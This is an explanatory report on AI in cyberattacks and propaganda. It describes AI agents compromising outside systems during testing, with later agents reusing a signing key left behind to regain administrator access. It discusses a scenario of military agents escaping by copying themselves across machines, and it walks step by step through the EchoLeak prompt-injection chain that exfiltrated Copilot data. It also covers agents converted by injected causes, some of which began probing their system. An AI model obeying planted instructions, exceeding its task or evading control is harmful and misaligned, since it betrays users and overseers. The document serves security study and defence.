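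In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' agents, but less so about attackers who run their own models, since they can leave these protections out.

### Could a military cyber agent escape?

OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) considers what might happen if a state lost control of an autonomous agent it had built as a weapon. Dubber and Lazar argue that AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of an attack, so the main technical task left is to combine them. States would have reason to aim such a weapon at electricity, fuel and water supplies to gain leverage over rivals.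 A weaker state might also want a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if its leaders are killed or cut off. Competition would encourage states to deploy these weapons before testing them properly.

The danger would then come from software's ability to copy itself, whereas a runaway drone eventually needs fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that divides itself among many computers and keeps spare copies of each part, so defenders can never be sure they have removed it all.

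Dubber and Lazar's technical premise has held up well. In 2025 they thought autonomous decisions about the final objective were the weakest link, and a year later OpenAI's agents planned and carried out an intrusion lasting several days. The evidence about states is thinner. GTG-20006 shows that state-linked spies will automate a great deal, but its operators wanted information and kept control of the targeting. Governments also have good reasons to keep close control of a weapon that could start a war by hitting the wrong power grid. Dubber and Lazar say there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

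The premise about copying is the most doubtful, because an escaped model would need other computers to run on. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on July 12 when many of their runs ended. OpenAI later shut the models down and locked away their weights.

Dubber and Lazar admit that splitting a model across distant machines makes it slow and demands a lot of bandwidth, but they regard these as engineering problems. They argue that defenders might not notice such large files moving, since thieves have repeatedly taken hundreds of gigabytes undetected. They also reject the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile, pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. But those programs were only a few hundred kilobytes each and could run on an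 ordinary office computer, while a large AI model needs powerful chips for as long as it operates, and the chips' owner may notice. An agent could instead use a stolen account with an AI company, as some criminals do, but the company could then cut it off.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument, that an attack can outlast the agents that started it even if none of them copies itself. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and some forging code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

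Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would solve the problem, because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and showing an inspector a secret flaw destroys its value. They recommend dividing critical networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls and storing essential records on paper. These measures would also help against human attackers, so they are worth having even if no military agent ever escapes.

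### Whom does automation favour?

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides put more effort into finding zero-days, flaws that a program's developers and users do not yet know about.

Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

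*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the results are as follows:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two sides that each find a few flaws will rarely find the same ones. Once both have found half, further effort helps the defender, because fewer flaws are left to fix. Better AI tools have the same effect. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated bug finding to favour attackers until it could find most flaws, if everything else stayed the same. They also noted that if both sides used similar tools, they might find the same flaws, which would help the defender sooner.

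The defender's later advantage depends on flaws running out. If developers add new flaws faster than anyone can find them, the defender never catches up. AI coding assistants could make this worse because they can introduce flaws into the software they help write.

Defences also need to last. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI to wear down existing defences. The more a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains by finding a way round it, so a defender's early advantage can shrink as it spends more. GTG-20006's rebuilding loop is a real example. The two models may both be right, because they describe different kinds of defence. Software repairs usually last, whereas a description of a piece of malware becomes useless when the malware changes. This suggests that defenders should put more of their AI effort into repairing software than into recognising known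 malware.

Developers can also give defenders a head start. In the example above, if the defender has already found 50 flaws when the attacker has found 30, the attacker can use 15 of them instead of 21. Guru and colleagues describe two Anthropic schemes that could help. Project Glasswing examines the hacking abilities of the company's most capable model before wider release, so that Anthropic can prepare safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program lets approved security workers keep using Claude for tasks that attackers might also request, which could help companies when filters block their investigations, as happened to Hugging Face's staff. Guru and colleagues report no results from either scheme. Any head start also ends when attackers get a model of similar ability, and the verification scheme only works if Anthropic can tell a real defender from someone like GTG-1002's operators.

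### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI is already finding flaws for both attackers and defenders. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., May 2026) describes a flaw that security researchers found by pairing AI models with human experts. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and people had been searching the affected part of it for flaws for years. Meanwhile, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude examine network equipment around the clock, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

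Fixing software flaws is harder to automate than finding them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which AI found 77% of the planted flaws but patched only 61%. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker who also found 77% could exploit about 18% of all the flaws if the defender fixed everything it found, but 30% if the defender fixed only 61%. These figures hold only if the two sides find flaws independently, so they probably overstate the danger from attackers who use similar tools.

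A patch protects only those who install it. On October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker take control of a server without a password. OffSeq, which tracks security threats, reports that attempts to exploit the flaws began shortly before the release.

OffSeq also lists confirmed attacks on real systems, including devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and says that millions of servers remain vulnerable. A model in which defenders fix every flaw they find does not fit this episode well, because organisations that are slow to fix a flaw stay exposed after everyone else has learned about it.

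Many organisations are slow to fix security flaws. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. According to the 2025 safety report, the time available to fix a disclosed flaw has fallen to days in some cases. Large technology companies may be able to keep up by using AI to find and repair flaws before they release their software. Many smaller firms lack the staff to keep up and have little reason to try until they are attacked. Murphy and Stone expect most of them to spend more on security only after attackers have done substantial damage.

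## How can an outsider take over someone else's AI agent?

Most of the attackers described so far used an AI company's model as customers or ran their own agents. An outsider can also take over an agent that the victim runs. The agent may already have the victim's files, logins and permissions, so the attacker may only need to put some text where the agent will read it.

### How text becomes an order

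Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's emails. The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the emails into one long text, and the model responds to all of it. If an email from a stranger contains an instruction, the model may carry it out as if the worker had given it, even if the worker never opens the email. This attack is called prompt injection.

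Older software had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form that asked for a name, and a badly written program would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that it never treats a name as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, explain that many applications mix instructions and outside material in the same ordinary language, with no reliable way to keep them apart. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that a program cannot check free-form language against a fixed format the way it can check a date or a postcode.

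Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would make it much less useful, because people often want an assistant to follow a colleague's notes or a software set-up guide. The model therefore has to judge which instructions its principal would want it to follow, using evidence that the attacker partly wrote. Models can get this right, as Claude did when it spotted the instructions planted in Datadog's problem reports, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

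### What an attacker needs

If an agent can only read public web pages and write summaries, the worst result of following a planted instruction is probably a bad summary. Data theft becomes possible when the agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has some way of sending information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

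Removing any one of these stops the theft. Without private data, the assistant has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text that its owner wrote, the attacker cannot reach it. If it cannot send anything out, only the owner will see any secret it puts in its answer. But people buy assistants for this combination. An assistant that handles email, for example, has to read the owner's messages, including those from strangers, and send replies.

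An agent can do other kinds of harm on a stranger's orders without seeing any secrets, if it can delete files or make payments. The order to relabel Datadog's reports was of this kind. Sewani writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that the damage grows with the agent's privileges, so an agent that can run commands or pay bills is a much better target than one that only summarises.

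### EchoLeak from start to finish

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Only employees could use it, but anyone could email them. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

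In the original disclosure of EchoLeak (Ravia, 2025), the researchers describe writing an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the model, but it let this email through because the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

The email then stayed in the mailbox. Copilot searches for relevant material before it answers a question, so the researchers made the email cover several common office subjects to make retrieval more likely. When Copilot retrieved it, the stranger's email and the company's confidential material ended up in the same text. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive information it could see into a web address in its answer.

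That address could carry the information out, because anyone who runs a website can see the addresses visitors request, including anything written into them. Microsoft had foreseen this and built a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made the address point to an image, which browsers load automatically.

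As a further protection, Microsoft let the browser load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched material from other sites on request, and it passed the secret to the researchers' server. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. The email also included a request that Copilot not mention it, so the answer gave no clue to the source of the attack.

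Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The details became public on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against its customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a working product, and they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. That is too strong. The only people known to have carried out the attack were the researchers who reported it, and Willison regards it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The more defensible claim is Ravia's, that it was the first in a major AI application to need no particular action from the victim. (Aim Security was also selling a defence against this kind of attack.)

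Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and each failed for a different reason. The first missed an unusual wording, the second missed an unusual format, and the third allowed connections to a service that an attacker could use to make requests. Ravia argues that the underlying fault was that an outside email could direct Copilot to internal data. He compares this to a program with few privileges using those of a more powerful one. On this view, the link filter needed fixing, but fixing it left other assistants with the same basic weakness.

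### How common are planted instructions?

EchoLeak shows what skilled researchers could do, but not what criminals try. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves between two and three billion public web pages a month. Google first searched for typical phrases, and many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and had people check the results.

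Most of the real examples were crude. Some were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others came from businesses that wanted AI assistants to recommend them, or from site owners trying to keep AI systems away. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, and thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts for either month, so the figure shows growing interest but not how much malicious material there was.

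Forcepoint, a security company, published its own findings in the same week. Sewani describes ten live injections, including one designed to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal and another designed to steer agents towards a donation link. He treats them as weapons in active use, but a few look more like jokes or complaints from site owners, such as instructions to write a poem about corn or put the word "cows" into summaries. Sewani names no agent that obeyed any of the ten. Different sites shared the same wording, which he takes as a sign of organised tools, but people also copy jokes and homemade defences from each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two studies and concludes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

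Khodayari and colleagues provide the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They then added cases from two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. These had the following aims, and some had more than one:

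| Aim of the injection | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling the AI's output or disrupting its system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

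Nine of the 13 theft attempts only tried to get the AI to reveal its developer's instructions. In the Common Crawl part of the collection, the sites' operators had written roughly 81% of the injections. So most of the injections found came from website owners using an attacker's technique to defend themselves against the companies that collect their pages.

The injections also rarely worked. The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The models complied in at most 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and the smaller models complied most often. When the page kept its structure, so that a model could see which parts were comments or hidden text, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An attacker can still profit from low rates, because showing a page to another visitor costs nothing extra. If a page fools 1% of payment agents, ten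 out of every thousand that read it will send the money.

All of these counts probably miss the more dangerous attacks. The EchoLeak email didn't mention AI, so a search for typical prompt injection phrases would probably have missed it. No web archive includes private mailboxes, and Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. The web studies are good evidence that crude injections are rare and mostly harmless, but they provide very little evidence about attackers who write a careful message to one chosen company.

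### When agents take orders from each other

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, so one may read web pages while another writes code or handles payments. The agent that reads strangers' text then no longer holds the company's secrets, but messages between agents can still bring together private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The attack in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) enters through agents that deal with the outside world and targets a different agent that has the power to act, which may be several messages away.

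The receiving agent may also be less wary of requests from other agents. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious requests from a fellow agent succeeded against models that resisted the same injection when it came directly. This is understandable, since an agent in a team is supposed to do what the other agents ask. Some of OpenAI's agents may have joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 for this reason.

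An injection can include an instruction to copy itself to other agents. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated this in 2024. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) compares the spread to an epidemic, because each compromised agent can compromise others through the normal messages it sends them.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested how far a persuasive idea could spread this way. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one a secret mission to convert the rest to a cause. The causes ranged from whale welfare to AI rule over humans. The agent with the mission could only send messages. The others each had 30 turns and then wrote notes for their future selves. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the cause.

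To find messages that spread well, the researchers had a model rewrite the secret mission over many generations and kept the most successful versions. The mildest causes spread among agents running on nearly all the models they tried. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents drifted from their coding task and set up a project to preserve whale sounds. The cause of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, and in one case the agents stopped work and began probing the system they were running on. It did not spread among agents running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but GPT-5.4 comes from OpenAI.

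A short warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. This is encouraging, but the attack had not been optimised to get past the warning, and a later attack might be. The experiment also started with an agent already converted by its own instructions, so it measured what happens after an outsider gets in and does not show how hard getting in would be.

### Does the layout matter?

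Papadopoulos and colleagues also changed which agents could message each other. In the first arrangement, the converted agent could message all five of the others. In the second, it could message only one, and that agent could message the remaining four. The ideas spread much less in the second arrangement, mostly because they failed to spread from that intermediate agent to the other four.

To see why, suppose a message converts each agent that receives it with probability 0.3, counting only first attempts. An attacker who can reach all five agents converts 1.5 of them on average and has about a 17% chance of converting none. If the attacker can reach only one agent, which must pass the message on, the average falls to 0.66 (0.3 for the go-between, plus 0.3 × 4 × 0.3 for the rest), and the chance of converting none rises to 70%. The go-between must also be as persuasive as the attacker.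 The researchers had bred their messages in the first arrangement, where converted agents didn't need to persuade others.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about keeping a company's agents apart. It compared 13 ways of organising agents, using harmful tasks in a web browser, in code and on a desktop computer. The attacker was a malicious user who openly asked for harm, so the study tested misuse rather than injection. It is still relevant because an outsider who takes over the agent that gives the others orders could then ask them for the same things.

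In a star layout, one coordinating agent gives jobs to specialists, who do not talk to each other. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and in a mesh all of them can talk directly. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that teams running on GPT-4o completed, with four specialists in each team:

| Layout | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
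| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star did badly in the browser because the coordinator broke the harmful job into single clicks and page visits, so no specialist saw enough to object. Splitting a task defeats a filter in the same way. In the mesh, every agent could see the whole goal, and the team refused 78% of tasks at the planning stage, compared with 45% for the star. The chain was worst for code, probably because the agents worked in the usual order of design, coding, review and testing. By the time a harmful request reached the later agents, it looked like a normal specification.

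With two specialists instead of four, the star completed 38% of the harmful browser tasks, nearly four times as many as the single agent. It also did slightly better on harmless tasks, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem. Letting the agents share a complete record of their work did not reliably help. The mesh then completed fewer harmful coding tasks (15% instead of 20.6%), but the star completed more (23.8% instead of 17.5%).

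The choice of model mattered at least as much as the layout. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any layout, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. GPT-4o is an old model, so the table is better evidence of how layouts can differ than of what current systems would do. The desktop figures also come from only 44 tasks, so the gap between the single agent and the chain is five tasks.

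Open communication between agents had opposite effects on security in the two studies. It let a converted agent reach every other agent directly, but in the browser tests it also let every agent see what the team was really doing. A company that restricts communication to stop a converted agent from converting others may leave its agents unable to recognise a harmful job. The studies used different tasks and different attackers, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger, and Hagag and colleagues advise testing each system separately.

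### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Five days later, Binance reported that one of its own AI tools had played a part. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes the main steps of the theft.

The attackers began in June. An engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, searched online for a way to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were.

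In September they approached another engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) describes an online meeting with the head of a company that did not exist. The engineer then downloaded a coding assignment containing malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet engineers' machines. One of those machines had permission to deploy new software to Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers used that permission and stolen credentials to run the program that took the money. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and it is covering its customers' losses. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, but North Korea denies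 the accusation.

People soon disagreed about AI's role in the theft. The day after it, before Binance had published its account, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National that he saw "no sign AI was used here" (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, by contrast, warned in Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* that AI can now search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people can. Nothing in Binance's published account shows the thieves using AI this way, though Zhao may well be right about what AI can do. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed staff who write software by describing it to an AI. This fits the download in June, but the September trap was an ordinary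 coding test.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the only new element was the use of the victim's AI, which security experts discuss less than attackers' use of their own AI. He did not think the rest required a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. The tampered installer, false recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions were all familiar.

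Segal's reading fits the known facts best. The attackers used the AI tool to get from one engineer's computer to two more important ones, which was an essential step in this theft. They might have found another way, since they already had a machine inside the company and knew whom to target. They also could not have used the tool to move the money without the deployment permission.

It is also unclear whether this was prompt injection. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean that the attackers fed the tool false instructions, exploited an ordinary software flaw in it, or just used it from the engineer's computer. In the last case, the tool was following commands from someone who appeared to be a legitimate user. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool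 used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, and is keeping some of its other security measures private. If the attackers did just use the engineer's access, even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped them, but tighter limits on what the tool could do to other people's computers might have.

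## How do propaganda networks use and mislead AI systems?

Propagandists misuse AI models to write and translate articles and to run fake social media accounts. They also publish false stories where chatbots will find them, so that the chatbots repeat the stories to people who would never have visited the propagandists' websites. A chatbot can spread these stories while trying to answer honestly, even if the pages contain no hidden instructions.

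### From bot networks to swarms

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian organisation, ran a large network of fake Twitter accounts. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the network's content, according to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026). Researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout.

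Propaganda networks promote a message by repeating it. Many accounts post similar text on a schedule, and the platform's ranking system treats the posts as if they were popular. The repetition also makes the networks detectable, because detectors flag accounts that behave too much alike to be independent.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI agents could remove this weakness. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to replies and to whatever gets attention, can work across several platforms, and need little human supervision. While an old bot could post a slogan about a candidate a thousand times, an agent in a swarm could spend months chatting about football in a local group, then mention the candidate and argue back when someone disagrees.

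The main danger is false agreement. Suppose you think the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a rumour, and that each independent confirmation from a stranger should double the odds in its favour. After ten confirmations, you would multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and think the rumour about as likely as not. But if one operator wrote all ten, which you have no way of knowing, they should count as one confirmation at most.

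### What the exposed operations achieved

The influence section of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine operations that used Claude. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, up to Category Six:

| Operator | Main output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Four |
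| Operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | Three |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories for video livestreams | Three |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
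| Turkish technology company | About 1,000 fake accounts for a campaign in Malaysia | Two |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Fake accounts and the impersonation of an activist | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50 | One |

The ninth operation, which has no rating, consisted of four accounts that supplied material to Russian state media. One of their Telegram posts got about 2,000 views, while other material was broadcast.

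Most of the content drew little or no response from real people. The content that reached the most people ran on radio and television stations that already had audiences. The category ratings measure how far content spread, not whether people believed it. The Bangladeshi operation was rated Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience.

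The People's Mojahedin Organization, an Iranian opposition movement, came closest to running a swarm. Its staff shared an AI agent whose long-term memory files held approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing content without someone directing each session. The operators also had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know Claude was writing. But a committee still approved content, so people supervised the operation much more closely than the definition of a swarm suggests.

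The other operations mostly used AI as a cheap way to produce text. The French agency's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, the kind of repetition that older detectors catch. Claude refused some requests. When the operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, it refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.

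OpenAI's recent cases look similar. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, which published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it, but 34 of the 36 institute articles that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. The posts typically got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

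Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described two Chinese campaigns, one blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and the other attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Neither got much real engagement. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how the public sees data centres, but its finding that the campaigns failed does not obviously serve that interest.

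Some propagandists barely check what they publish. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 AI-written propaganda sites and found traces of the instructions given to the model on 50 of them. One text included a checklist item headed "Talk About Putin Positively". Another AI model searched the sites, so the count may contain some errors.

### How a false story gets into an honest answer

When somebody asks a chatbot about recent news, it often searches the web and writes an answer from some of the results. Results for a well-known subject will probably include reports from established news organisations, but a search for an obscure or invented event may return almost nothing except propaganda. Researchers call this gap a data void.

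For example, one false story claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. The platform had never been available in Ukraine. Reporters rarely write about bans that did not happen, so a search for the ban would mostly return pages from the people who invented it. The chatbot might then repeat the story even if the story was not in its training data.

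Publishers can also make their pages easier for chatbots to find and cite, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. *AI Manipulation*, a web page by a co-author of a study from the British think tank Demos, counts more than 50 companies selling this service. They mostly work for ordinary brands, but a propagandist could use the same methods.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that launched in April 2022 and has no connection with the old Communist Party newspaper. The French government agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, translated into dozens of languages. They published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024.

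Very few people read the network's sites. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, 2025) cites an estimate of 955 monthly visitors for one of the main English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, concludes that the network writes for search engines and AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but he was not speaking for the network. Its operators may simply be paid by the article, or want impressive numbers to show their sponsors.

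### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, asking about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

Seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, another team ran a test of its own. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, used five of NewsGuard's questions, three about widely debunked claims and five about obscure details found in Pravda stories. They put them to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland. Their results were much less alarming:

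| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers supporting or repeating a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two studies differ far more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they linked to Pravda. The wording of the questions probably explains part of this. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no links to Pravda in the answers. NewsGuard's overall figure would still have been 33% if the chatbots had never repeated a false claim in reply to a neutral question but had done so in half of their other replies.

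But neutral questions sometimes got false answers. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of treating warnings about disinformation as disinformation. But NewsGuard's published rules count such warnings as debunks, so the criticism applies at most to answers that repeat a claim with only a caveat.

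The choice of chatbots also affected the results. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, compared with 3.8% for Copilot, and NewsGuard did not report how each of the ten chatbots it tested performed. Answers may also have improved over time, because by late April coverage of NewsGuard's audit had put accurate information about some of these stories online and developers had had a chance to respond.

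The lower figure is probably the better guide for someone who asks a neutral question. NewsGuard's is more relevant to people who have already heard a rumour and ask about it as though it were true. Neither figure measures how often people ask about these stories.

### Is the Pravda network to blame?

Chatbots could have picked up the Pravda network's claims from other sources. NewsGuard counted about 151 false answers, but only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those debunked the claim. So at least 95 false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. But the network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot can repeat one without drawing on a Pravda page.

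Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the links better than deliberate manipulation does. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda came from NewsGuard's questions or from the researchers' own questions about obscure details. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. If the network had influenced the models in general, the researchers would expect links in answers to all kinds of questions. They also think an operation designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything.

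The study's evidence for data voids is good, but it does not rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover some neglected subjects by chance, without needing to know which ones they are. The study was also small, as its authors acknowledge, with 416 answers to only 13 questions. It still suggests a useful remedy, since an accurate article on a neglected subject would help whether or not anyone had planned to exploit the gap.

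### What later audits found

Later studies have used different material, so their figures do not form a trend. The largest came from Demos in July 2026. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos asked five models, in English, French and German, about 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights group set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force.

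About 17% of the answers helped the propagandists by endorsing a claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 31% discussed the subject without mentioning that the group was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. One model cited the group as evidence that Ukraine was processing human bodies into meat. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model, GPT-4.1 Mini, which was available only to developers. Mistral likewise said the study had tested a raw model, not its finished product. These are fair reasons not to apply the figures to the best chatbots of 2026, but many businesses build services on small, cheap models.

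*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found further evidence that a question's wording affects which sources AI systems cite. According to The Insider, 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state or its disinformation operations. The figure was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for openly manipulative ones.

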